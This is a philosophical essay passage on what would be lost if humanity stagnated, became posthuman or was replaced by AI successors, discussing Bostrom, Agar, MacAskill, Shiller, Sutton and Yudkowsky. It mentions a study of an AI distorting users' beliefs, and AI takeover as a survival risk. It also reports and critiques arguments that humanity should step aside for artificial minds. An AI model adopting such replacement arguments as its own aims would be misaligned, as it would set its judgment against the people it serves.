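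People can also hand over private decisions one at a time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but higher rates when people asked about relationships and lifestyle. Some users had the model write whole personal messages and then appeared to send them word for word. An apology written this way may be more graceful than the sender's own, but the recipient learns little about the sender from it. Friendship and marriage depend on people deciding for themselves what to say and whom to forgive, so if they stopped doing this, part of ordinary life would be lost. In the extreme case that Finneron-Burns mentions, people depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence.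 Very few of the goods on the list would then remain.

Friendship does not depend on having a say in collective decisions, since the peasants had friends without one. But a king needed his peasants to grow food and fight wars, and he had to worry that they might revolt. The people in the comfortable world have no such leverage over the systems that feed them. Parents there could not be confident that their grandchildren would live as well as they did, and could do nothing if they saw things getting worse.

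Kulveit and colleagues doubt that well-designed AI systems would protect people enough, even if each person had a loyal AI adviser and negotiator. An optimist would say that such systems could protect people better than voting ever did. But a perfectly loyal adviser can still operate in an economy where the firms that spend least on human wishes grow fastest. Strong laws might prevent that, if people passed them while they still could.

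If the comfort were guaranteed for ever, the case against this world would be much weaker. Many people already live happily without taking any interest in politics. Someone who cares only about friends, family, play and dinner would have little to object to except what had happened to work. Anyone who still thought something terrible had happened must value self-government for its own sake, which makes them more like Aristotle's citizens than like the Puritans' shepherd.

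## Does it lie in what humans could become?

The people of a village that never changed might be content for a million years, but they would never find out whether there were better ways to live. Transhumanists think there are. According to *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), they want technologies for improving human abilities to be widely available, and individuals to decide for themselves which ones to use. The paper contrasts them with bioconservatives, who generally oppose using technology to change human nature. If transhumanists are right about what is possible, most of the value of humanity's future may lie in kinds of lives that nobody has yet been able to live.

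### What a posthuman would be

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds anything a present human could reach without new technology. He lists three central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as a feeling for music, humour or mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people.

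One of these is enough, so a farmer with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for five hundred years would be a posthuman. Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, was not, because her powers declined long before she died.

Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He sets aside the cost, the danger and the effects on society, so someone could accept both claims and still think that nobody should try to become posthuman.

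He begins by noting that people fit air bags in their cars, pay for medical research and send their children to school, so they evidently value health and understanding. He then argues that the people who have the most of a capacity, and are therefore best placed to judge it, still want more. For example, musically gifted people usually practise harder than people with no ear for music. He thinks it would be odd if every improvement up to the present human limit were worth having but none beyond it were.

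The evidence about health is the most persuasive. In one American survey that Bostrom cites, only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But 64 per cent said it would be worth dieting, exercising, avoiding stress and giving up alcohol and cigarettes if they could reach that age by doing so. He suspects that people answering the first question were tempted to sound as if they had come to terms with death. In another study, of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. A healthy year at 150 seems no different in kind from a healthy year at 50, so it is hard to see why it would be worth less.

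The argument about cognition is weaker. Bostrom admits that gifted musicians may have become so good because they were already keener on music than other people. If so, their eagerness doesn't show that they have discovered something in music that the rest of us can't appreciate. The argument about emotion is even harder to make, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Bostrom compares us to children who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and suggests that we may be missing other feelings in the same way.

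He also imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and tells the others that so large a country probably contains great riches. Likewise, beings with posthuman capacities could live in far more ways than we can, and it would be surprising if all the best ways to live were among those already open to us. But some of the new ways to live may also be worse than any we know. A mind capable of greater joy might be capable of worse agony than the torture Crisp had in mind. This is consistent with Bostrom's claims, since he says only that *some* posthuman lives would be good. But anyone who rests the value of humanity's future on those lives also needs a reason to expect our descendants to find the good ones.

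### Would it be good for us?

Even if posthuman lives would be excellent, people alive today might not benefit from becoming posthuman. Bostrom asks whether it would be good for an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, to turn into Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, but if the change erased Bloggs's memories, goals and personality, it would be more like dying than like becoming a great composer.

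Bostrom thinks people could become posthuman without losing themselves. The change could be slow and freely chosen at every step. It could add new abilities without removing old ones, and leave people with their memories, many of their basic desires and most of their friends. He points out that everyone has already been through a comparable change, since adults differ enormously from the babies they once were, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for a baby.

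In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, meaning the improvement of people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He holds that experiences and ways of living that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. A radically enhanced person might therefore lose touch with what had made her life worth living. For example, a mother who had loved teaching her son to swim might come to have little interest in swimming, and perhaps even in her son.

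In reply to a similar worry, Bostrom says that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. He is right about music, but enjoying other people's company may be different. Most adults are fond of small children, yet few would want to spend their whole lives with nobody else to talk to, and the gap between a posthuman and her unenhanced husband might be wider than the gap between an adult and a child. Bostrom accepts that a man deeply committed to a wife who doesn't want him to change might be better off staying as he is, but Bostrom considers this a special case. It may be more common than he supposes, since most people's strongest commitments are to other people.

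The comparison with growing up also overlooks that a baby has no settled attachments to give up. If a drug made a woman indifferent to her family and ecstatic about number theory, she would be glad afterwards that she had taken it, but that is no reason for her to take it now. Agar's objection is strong against sudden changes of this kind, but it is little reason to reject a longer healthy life, which would give people more time with those they love.

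Agar's argument also doesn't show that a future full of posthumans would be a poor one. Beings who were born posthuman would have their own friends and pleasures, and wouldn't miss ours. But Agar does give present people a reason to care less about such a future than about one in which they could recognise what mattered to them.

### Too much time and too little to do

Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would become tedious, and his argument also bears on very long lives. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who took an elixir that has kept her 42 years old for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to someone of her character has happened to her. She has become bored and cold, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks an immortal person would face a dilemma. If her character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust whatever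 interests someone like her. If it keeps changing, the person alive in the distant future may have so little in common with her that she has no reason to look forward to that person's life.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on immortality, since his posthumans have the capacity to stay healthy for a very long time and can stop using it when they like. Williams's argument gives them no reason to stop at 90, and people's plans often take longer than that. In *What is transhumanism*, Bostrom wonders what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they were still alive and healthy. He admits that they might have turned into rigid old men talking about their youthful achievements, but suggests that they might also have kept growing as artists.

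Bostrom agrees with Williams that an extremely long life would become static or repetitive unless the mind kept growing. He therefore accepts the second half of Williams's dilemma, that this growth may eventually weaken people's links with their earlier selves, but he thinks it can be good for them to keep developing anyway. This seems right for the next few centuries of a life but is less clear for the next million years, when a person's link to their earlier self might be no closer than ours to a remote ancestor.

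Humanity as a whole would also lose something if hardly anyone died. There would soon be room for very few children, and a planet of brilliant thousand-year-olds would have few newcomers to keep its life fresh, even if each person had found a way to avoid boredom.

Another worry is that posthumans would have nothing useful to do. Bostrom considers it in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines a "solved world" with mature technology and good government. People there would lose more than paid work. A pill would keep them as fit as jogging does now, and a machine might raise their children better than they could. Even most of what people do in their free time would lose its practical point.

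Bostrom thinks a great deal would remain. People could be enormously happy, have richer experiences than anyone has now, and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, like a climber who wants to reach a summit without a helicopter. Some purposes that aren't artificial might also survive, because they require a particular person to act. For example, a man who has promised to tend his brother's grave doesn't keep his promise if a machine does it for him.

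This last reply is the most convincing, and it brings Bostrom closer to the ordinary-life view. The purposes that survive best in his utopia come from ties to particular people, living or dead, and unenhanced humans already have such purposes. The solved world also lacks some of what made his earlier picture of posthuman life attractive. In the 2008 paper, he imagines someone who has just turned 170, enjoys music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, helps friends through misfortunes, and works with others to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Once her world's problems are solved, she will still have the music, but she will lose the sense of purpose she got from helping to solve them.

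### Gifts, and a test for bias

The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the wish for enhancement itself. In "The Case Against Perfection" (*The Atlantic*, 2004), he argues that people who try to perfect themselves or their children fail to appreciate that human talents are partly a gift. Parents should be "open to the unbidden", ready to love the child they get rather than one they have designed. He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity, because successful people who believed they had made their own talents would see less reason to share the rewards with those who had been less lucky.

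Bostrom answers that whether the wish to be posthuman reflects badly on someone is a separate question from whether being posthuman would be good. He also thinks posthuman capacities would be more like health, which is worth having however one gets it, than like an Olympic medal, which is worth little if the winner cheated. That seems a fair answer about long life or a better memory. But it doesn't address the point about solidarity, which concerns what happens to a society, a question Bostrom has set aside.

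Critics of enhancement also predict bad consequences, for instance that cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that some of these critics simply prefer things as they are. To check, they propose asking whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. For example, someone might think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence, even with a safe and cheap method. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they must believe that present human intelligence is at or very near the best possible level. Few of the many possible levels can be best, so the critic needs to explain why ours would be one of them.

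Sometimes there is a good explanation. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace doors, beds and cars. Natural selection has probably produced a good ratio of heart size to body size. But it shaped human minds for life on the savanna, where nobody had to read, and it favoured traits that helped people leave descendants, whether or not those traits made them happy.

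A critic could say that the drawbacks or risks of changing outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord answer with an example. Poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, and nobody can remove it. Doctors give everyone a gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become cleverer than ever unless they intervene. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But then it seems the therapy would also have been a good idea if there had never been any poison, since the result would have been the same.

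The example works against people who say that greater intelligence would do more harm than good. It works less well against Sandel. As Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, he may pass their test, because he seems to think that parents should have less influence over what their children are like than they already do. A follower of Cohen could also refuse to poison the water, since he wants to conserve particular people, friendships and traditions, not the average score on an intelligence test.

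More importantly for transhumanism, Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less conclusive about very large changes. Our present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best, but it is not so unlikely that the best level lies somewhere between ours and that of a being a thousand times as clever. Posthuman capacities are by definition far beyond ours. The test therefore supports taking a first step and then applying it again, perhaps many times, but it doesn't show that the steps lead all the way to posthumanity.

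Those who object to longer lives face the same question. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that living too long might make life less valuable, and considered whether people should then want to undo some of the previous century's gains in lifespan. It said it would not favour shorter lives, but did not regard the present lifespan as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should explain why the length in between is better.

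### Stagnation as a catastrophe

Bostrom concludes that if becoming posthuman could be so good, never doing so could be a great loss. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, he included outcomes in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. In a later paper, he called one type of existential catastrophe "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. A delay of a few thousand years would not count as permanent stagnation.

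Suppose that lives in the unchanging village have an average welfare of 10, posthuman lives would average 100, and the same number of people would live in either future. A totalist must then say that stagnation would lose 90 per cent of the value that extinction would lose. Most other people will not think that the village, with its weddings and friendships, is so close in value to a dead planet. They may doubt that any life could be ten times as good as a happy human one, or that total welfare is the right thing to compare.

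Unlike the absence of people after extinction, stagnation has living victims. If researchers could cure ageing and a government stops them for good, people alive at the time die earlier than they would have. Someone with a person-affecting view can count this as a harm, but it doesn't extend to most of the later villagers. In the posthuman future, different couples would have met and had different children, so most of these villagers would never have existed and can't complain that they would have been better off.

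Ord avoids tying humanity's potential to any one kind of descendant, though he too thinks that keeping humanity as it is now forever might waste most of that potential. *The Precipice* describes this potential in terms of duration, scale and quality. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, and the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions more. Our galaxy has over a hundred billion stars, and Ord calculates that people who could travel just six light years at a time could reach almost all of them. The best moments in people's lives now pass quickly, but he thinks they show how good life could be more of the time, and he expects that even better experiences are possible.

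These are claims about what could happen, so they depend on what "potential" includes. Maheshwari points out in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, that the futures still open to humanity include ages of war, genocide and mass suffering. If extinction is bad because it closes off everything that is possible, then it is bad partly because it prevents these horrors, which is absurd. She suggests restricting potential to the good futures. That fixes the definition, but extinction would still prevent bad futures as well as good ones, and a fair assessment has to count both. This is another reason to think in terms of expected value, as Greaves recommends.

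Maheshwari also suspects that talk of fulfilling potential implies a final stage. This raises the questions of whether extinction after that stage would be merely regrettable, and how anyone would know that humanity had not already reached it. Ord could reply that fulfilling one's potential is often a way of living rather than an endpoint, since a pianist who has fulfilled her potential does not stop playing. On that reading, though, a long period of flourishing is good because of what people do and enjoy in it, and the word "potential" adds little to the explanation.

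Ord suggests thinking about these matters from the point of view of humanity, as if it were a single agent that could be wise or foolish. Maheshwari replies that a group normally counts as an agent only if it has some way of making decisions together, and humanity, scattered across the world and across centuries, has none. She thinks the better question may be how it could become an agent. We can still ask what it would be wise for everyone to do if they could coordinate, as people already ask about climate change. But if humanity could act as a single agent, it could also make its worst mistakes everywhere at once.

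### Is humanity young?

Ord compares humanity to a person with most of their life still ahead. Many people find the death of a child especially terrible, and Ord thinks extinction now would be terrible for a similar reason. Gregory Kavka made the same comparison earlier, in 1978.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) rejects this way of thinking. As Maheshwari explains, he doubts that human history has any goal that it would be tragic to miss. He also thinks that a species cannot die young the way a person can. Humanity is in its childhood now if it lasts another million years, but in its old age if it ends tomorrow.

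Maheshwari suggests that Ord could answer both points by saying that humanity does have a goal, achieving its full potential, and that it is still very young on a geological timescale. The first answer will not persuade Lenman, because it asserts what he denies. The second is more promising. A girl who dies at ten has not reached old age, since we know how long people usually live, and we also know roughly how long species usually last. If a typical species survives for a million years, then humanity at 200,000 is like a sixteen-year-old who could expect to live to 80.

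Still, the figure for a typical species shows only that humanity might have lasted longer. We know what adulthood would add to a sixteen-year-old's life, but species don't grow up in that sense, and nobody has seen an adult civilisation. People learned to write about 5,000 years ago and to fly little more than a century ago. That could mean humanity is only getting started, but it would also fit a short burst of progress followed by a long plateau.

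Knutzen holds that humanity's history can have meaning as a person's life can. Masny (2025) replies in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if the two kinds of meaning are alike, our reasons for preventing extinction differ substantially from the ones Knutzen gives.

Ord could drop the comparison and say that if much better futures are possible, never having them would be a great loss, whether or not humanity is young. But he would then have to rely on the value of those futures and explain who or what loses them, just as defenders of the argument from additional lives must.

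### Surviving and flourishing

Many people who worry about humanity's potential have concentrated on preventing extinction. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that making the future better if humanity survives may matter about as much. His essay opens a series, *Better Futures*, two parts of which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. In the formal version, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the expected value of the future is roughly the product of two numbers:

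*V* = *S* × *F*

*S*, for surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or an AI takeover. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill's illustrative figures are 0.8 for *S* and 0.1 for *F*, which he says are close to his own views. These make the future's value 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making flourishing complete while survival stayed at 0.8 would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 0.1 to just 0.125 would add as much value as removing every risk to survival.

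MacAskill thinks *F* is so low because the future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what it could be. People asked to describe a utopia usually imagine something like their own society without its worst faults, and he suspects that this is much closer to today's world than to the best possible one. He and Moorhouse argue that a flourishing future is a narrow target and that later people are unlikely to aim for it. The target could be narrow if, for example, a future's value were the product of its scores, from 0 to 1, on ten separate things, such as how people treat animals or digital minds. A society that scored 0.8 on every one would then have a value of only about 0.11.

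The conclusion depends heavily on these numbers, as a few other starting points show:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from complete flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Someone who holds the ordinary-life view might choose the last row. She thinks humanity would have most of what is worth having if people everywhere had good health, freedom and friends, so survival would then matter more than improvement. A totalist will choose a figure far below 0.1. If humanity could fill a hundred billion solar systems with happy people, a billion splendid years on Earth alone would score almost nothing. Many readers will take that as a sign that something is wrong with the scale. The model gives a clear answer only to people who already agree about population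 axiology and how good a life can be.

Averaging also hides differences that matter. *F* would be 0.1 if humanity were certain to get a future worth a tenth of the best, but also if it had a 55 per cent chance of the best future and a 45 per cent chance of one exactly as bad as the best is good (0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1). The model gives these two prospects the same value, but most people would not, and Crisp certainly wouldn't. If *F* were below zero, a better chance of survival would lower the expected value of the future. MacAskill says such terrible futures deserve serious attention, though his series is mainly about making good futures better.

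Multiplying *S* by *F* can mislead in another way, because the two may not be independent. MacAskill points out that a world which only just avoids destruction is probably badly run, so its future may be worse than average. This makes work on survival look less valuable than the simple calculation suggests. On the other hand, people who survive can keep trying to improve things, which counts in favour of putting survival first unless this century settles the quality of the future for good.

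MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody may know how to make the distant future flourish. With his figures, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and one more point of flourishing adds 0.008, so working on survival is the better use of effort if a point of it is more than eight times as easy to gain. That may well be the case, since governments know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, whereas few people in the past could have guessed how to improve the values of the present. His candidates for improving the distant future include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values rather than mere obedience, and deciding in good time how to govern space and what rights digital minds should have. These seem worth doing, but it is hard to say how much any would raise *F*.

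MacAskill recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be, rather than committing humanity to a particular utopia. In a viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, people with many different moral views could thrive, and they would make major decisions only after careful thought. Such a society might decide to become posthuman, or it might think hard about enhancement, for centuries if necessary, and choose to stay much as it is. Bostrom would have to call that second choice a catastrophe if it became permanent. He could fairly add that the people who made it had never lived the posthuman life they were rejecting, though they could answer that nobody can try every possible life before settling on one.

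## Would anything be lost if AI systems took humanity's place?

In most of the arguments so far, the alternative to a future with people is a world where nobody is left to think, love or find anything out. But if AI successors carried on with science, art and friendship after the last human died, people who want humanity to survive for the sake of those things would need another reason to regret our extinction.

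### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that once people can create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they should let humanity die out and leave the world to those beings. He relies on roughly these premises:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
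2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human faults such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. These beings would therefore live much better lives than we do, and would need fewer resources.
4. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
5. Replacing humanity could cost us little.
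6. Humans have no irreplaceable value great enough to outweigh the gain.

Shiller defends premise 4 with a climate example. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations, even though the people who suffer would not have been born under a different policy. He argues that if we have reason not to make the future worse in this way, we must also have reason to make it better. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can reject the premise, because nobody is worse off if the better beings never exist, but will then find it hard to explain why ruining the climate is wrong.

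Shiller doesn't want anyone to use force or commit suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have AI systems for company. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this, and claims only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". But he judges that the loss would be small mainly by whether the last people would be comfortable and content. Scheffler thinks people also want human friendships and celebrations to continue after their own deaths. For anyone who does, the end of humanity is itself a large loss, so premise 5 is only as plausible as premise 6.

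Shiller defends premise 6 by answering objections. Some people think that struggle and imperfection give human lives depth. He replies that designers could include as much imperfection as is good for a life, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans already had the right amount. He adds that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that solvency will mean more to them later. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller replies that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and land.

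He also considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He answers that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. But if we kept some humans, humanity would not be extinct. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with a welfare of 10 each or 100 billion artificial beings with a welfare of 50 each. Keeping a million humans would use a ten-thousandth of the Earth's resources, so the artificial beings would still have 99.99 per cent of the welfare they could have had. If they could also settle other planets, they might lose an even smaller share of their welfare by leaving the whole Earth to humans. Premises 1 to 4 are therefore a much better argument for creating such beings than for getting rid of ourselves.

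Shiller recognises that some readers will treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He may encourage them with a footnote saying it is about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial beings.

### Calling the machines our children

Some supporters of succession talk about descendants more than welfare. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Robot* (1999), he described them as humanity's best hope for a long future, and thought we should give them every advantage and bow out when we could no longer contribute.

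Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and error), thinks AI systems or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in 2025: no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should go, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

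The last step is the most doubtful. The cleverest people don't usually run countries, and power also depends on numbers, allies and what others will accept. Sutton could answer that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide than the gap between a professor and a president. Even if all four steps are right, they concern what will happen, not whether it will be good. Sutton agrees that some possible outcomes are bad.

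He gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building an intelligent machine would be a great success in that effort. He also sees designed intelligence as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars, and the planets where life arose. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people would understand the intelligence they designed and could change it as they liked. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's evolution. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he told a conference in Edmonton that people should approach it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

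The contrast between copying and designing doesn't fit current AI very well. Engineers design the training process, but they understand only part of what happens inside the resulting model. Being a later stage also doesn't make something better, since an unconscious machine replacing all life on Earth would be a new stage in the history of the universe too.

Sutton said we can choose to regard AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship would not be much comfort, since the Nazis were human and nobody would gladly hand the future to more Nazis. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether everyone could agree on any values. Patel thought not, but pointed out that parents teach their children honesty anyway.

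Sutton also said that change should be voluntary. That condition is attractive but hard to reconcile with his four steps. If succession will happen because nobody can stop it, the people who object will not have chosen it.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, looks for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future instead of us. In the episode *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, he and the astronomer Martin Rees explore Rees's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. Wright (2026) interviewed Faggella about whether a successor's sentience matters and which kinds of succession to avoid. Faggella's position is more demanding than Sutton's call to embrace whatever comes, because it leaves room to reject most possible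 successors as unworthy.

### Do people disagree about values or about facts?

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found little sign that differing values explain why guests on Lex Fridman's podcast disagree about AI and extinction. They used three AI models to break down the guests' arguments into premises, including unstated ones. On existential risk, they compared 26 optimistic conclusions with 43 pessimistic ones, which gave 1,118 pairs, and found a real disagreement in 1,072. They then looked for the earliest point at which each pair of arguments diverged.

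The disagreement started from a claim about causes in 36.9 per cent of these pairs and from a forecast in 26.7 per cent. It started from a moral claim in only 1.2 per cent, although moral claims made up 15.1 per cent of the premises. Truong and colleagues later extended the analysis to episodes up to March 2026 and allowed each pair to have several starting points of disagreement. The share involving value judgements rose to 11.1 per cent, which is still low but suggests that the first figure depended heavily on the method.

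The study did not sort guests by whether they would welcome an AI successor, and its method could hide disagreement about that question. The models attributed to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the unstated premise that humanity's destruction is bad, which he surely believes. But when both sides in a debate take such a premise for granted, they can't be disagreeing about it, whereas Shiller argues directly against it.

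The researchers' comparison with AI companions may be more relevant to succession. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, argued that they can relieve loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman preferred real human contact. He did not dispute the benefits she described, but disagreed with her about whether an artificial partner could provide the same good. Across the whole debate, value judgements made up 33.4 per cent of disagreements and 25.6 per cent of premises, though the difference was not statistically significant. People may likewise agree about everything AI systems can do and still disagree about whether they can replace humanity.

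### Would anyone be there?

Shiller's first premise requires that artificial minds can be conscious. He accepts that he can't defend this properly, but offers a short argument. Engineers can increasingly reproduce what neurons do, so a machine with the right structure should be able to behave as we do. If a being behaves like us because of similar mental processes, we should think it has similar experiences, as we do with other animals.

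The condition about similar processes matters because chatbots learn from vast amounts of human writing, much of it about feelings. They can describe grief convincingly whether or not they feel anything. A dog has no such material to copy, so its whimpering is better evidence of pain than a chatbot's complaint.

Researchers have tried to find better evidence of AI consciousness than conversation. In 2025 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues described a method of checking AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system. The method helps only if one of those theories is roughly right and what matters for consciousness is how a system processes information. Also in 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case even a perfect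 simulation of a brain might feel nothing. The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks the evidence does not settle whether AI systems could be conscious, and that we may never find out.

Shiller calls this kind of doubt very reasonable, but points out that it doesn't settle whether we should step aside if we learned that artificial minds could be conscious. He is right that doubt doesn't fully answer him, but it is still a strong reason not to act on his conclusion. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of conscious replacements is worth 5, and a future of unconscious ones is worth 0. Replacement then has the higher expected value only if the chance that they are conscious is above 20 per cent. Even above that level, it would be better to wait if people might learn more. Waiting a thousand years would lose only 0.01 per cent of a future 10 million years long, while a mistake would be permanent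 and nobody would be left to notice it.

### Conscious, but caring about nothing we value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, would dispute Shiller's second premise. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds that shape it inherit human values in detail. Because our values have many parts, he worried that losing just one could ruin the rest. He did not object to those minds having strange bodies.

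His best example is boredom. A mind that had nearly all our values but never got bored might find the single best experience it could have and repeat it forever. Nobody would suffer, but there would be no more stories, discoveries or friendships that changed over time. MacAskill makes the related point that a flourishing future may be a narrow target.

Yudkowsky was considering the whole range of possible minds, nearly all of which have no connection to humans. Today's AI systems learn from what people have written and then from people's judgements of their answers, so they are not a random sample of that range and may keep much more of human culture than he feared. But a system can learn to describe our values without being motivated by them. It is also unclear whether values learned this way would last if the systems designed their own successors for thousands of years.

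A supporter of succession might call Yudkowsky's requirement parochial and ask why human values should govern the universe. Yudkowsky can reply that we have to judge a future by some values, and that the wish to be fair to other kinds of mind is itself a human value, so a successor without it might not be fair to anyone. This reply is stronger against people who would accept any sufficiently intelligent successor than against Shiller, who wants the replacements to be kind, wise and good-humoured as well. No one yet knows how to build AI systems with those traits.

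### Being on humanity's side

Shiller thinks that if we could make such beings and be sure they were conscious, still preferring humanity would be a bias like favouring one's own race or sex. Peter Singer and others call this bias speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

Bernard Williams answered the charge in "The Human Prejudice". He agreed that humans have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, but only because the universe has no point of view. Nothing has cosmic importance, so our lack of it is no objection to our concern for human beings. In his view, people need no outside justification to care about their own kind, and someone's being human is an ordinary reason to help them. He thought racism was different because racists seldom treat skin colour as a reason in itself, and usually defend their conduct with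 false claims about how other people think or behave.

Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who come to Earth, study our history and conclude that things in this part of the universe will never improve unless they remove us. Some humans accept the aliens' reasoning and want to help. He thought the natural question to ask these humans was which side they were on.

The obvious objection is that a racist could ask the same question. Some racists do appeal to loyalty alone, without any false theory, and that doesn't make their loyalty any better. So Williams's comparison doesn't show that loyalty to a group is always acceptable. But loyalty to humanity has more in its favour than he needed to claim. Humans share a history and depend on one another, and if all of us disappeared, that would include everyone we love.

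Partiality toward humanity, like other partiality, should have limits. Parents may give their own child a home without offering the room to a needier stranger, but they may not rob the stranger. Similarly, we may decline to give up our place in the world to happier beings, but we may not torment conscious machines because they aren't human. Shiller thinks a utopia might need only that we "have the grace to step out of the way". But we would not admire parents who exchanged their daughter for a more cheerful girl, and it isn't obvious why we should judge a species that made way for happier beings differently.

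Finneron-Burns draws on Williams to explain why her definition of humanity includes human bodies. She grants that uploads or AI systems might be cultured and happy, live longer than we do and have more time for games. But on her account humanity would still have ended, and she concludes that this would be no better than extinction.

Her first claim can be true without the second. If everyone in a village dies and another people later settles there, the old community has not survived, but the place is better off than if it had stayed empty. Finneron-Burns may mean only that a continuing machine civilisation would not preserve humanity's own value, which is much easier to accept. She relies on the species, but notes that few people would mind if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species of *Homo*. This suggests that people care more about an unbroken line of parents and children than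 about the biological category. AI successors would break that line, although Moravec and Sutton try to extend the idea of a family to include them.

### Heirs in an emergency

Replacing humanity with AI is easier to justify if humanity is going to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine a slow threat, such as a worsening climate or a series of incurable viruses, that gives people time to prepare artificial heirs. Their example is a humanoid robot that learns a person's characteristics by imitation, an idea they take partly from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Unlike Shiller, they only need to claim that the heirs would be better than nothing, not that they would be better than humans.

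They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that we should try to pass it on. This choice of value suits their plan because perfect heirs could inherit all of it, which would be impossible if humanity's value were like the Sphinx's.

Lavazza and Vilaça say the heirs should be at least sentient or rational. These conditions differ greatly, because a rational machine that felt nothing would have no welfare and couldn't enjoy what it inherited. They suggest that even unconscious heirs could keep our knowledge and skills as a gift for any aliens who arrived later. That would be worth doing, but the heirs would be storing our knowledge for others, like a library, rather than benefiting from it themselves as descendants would.

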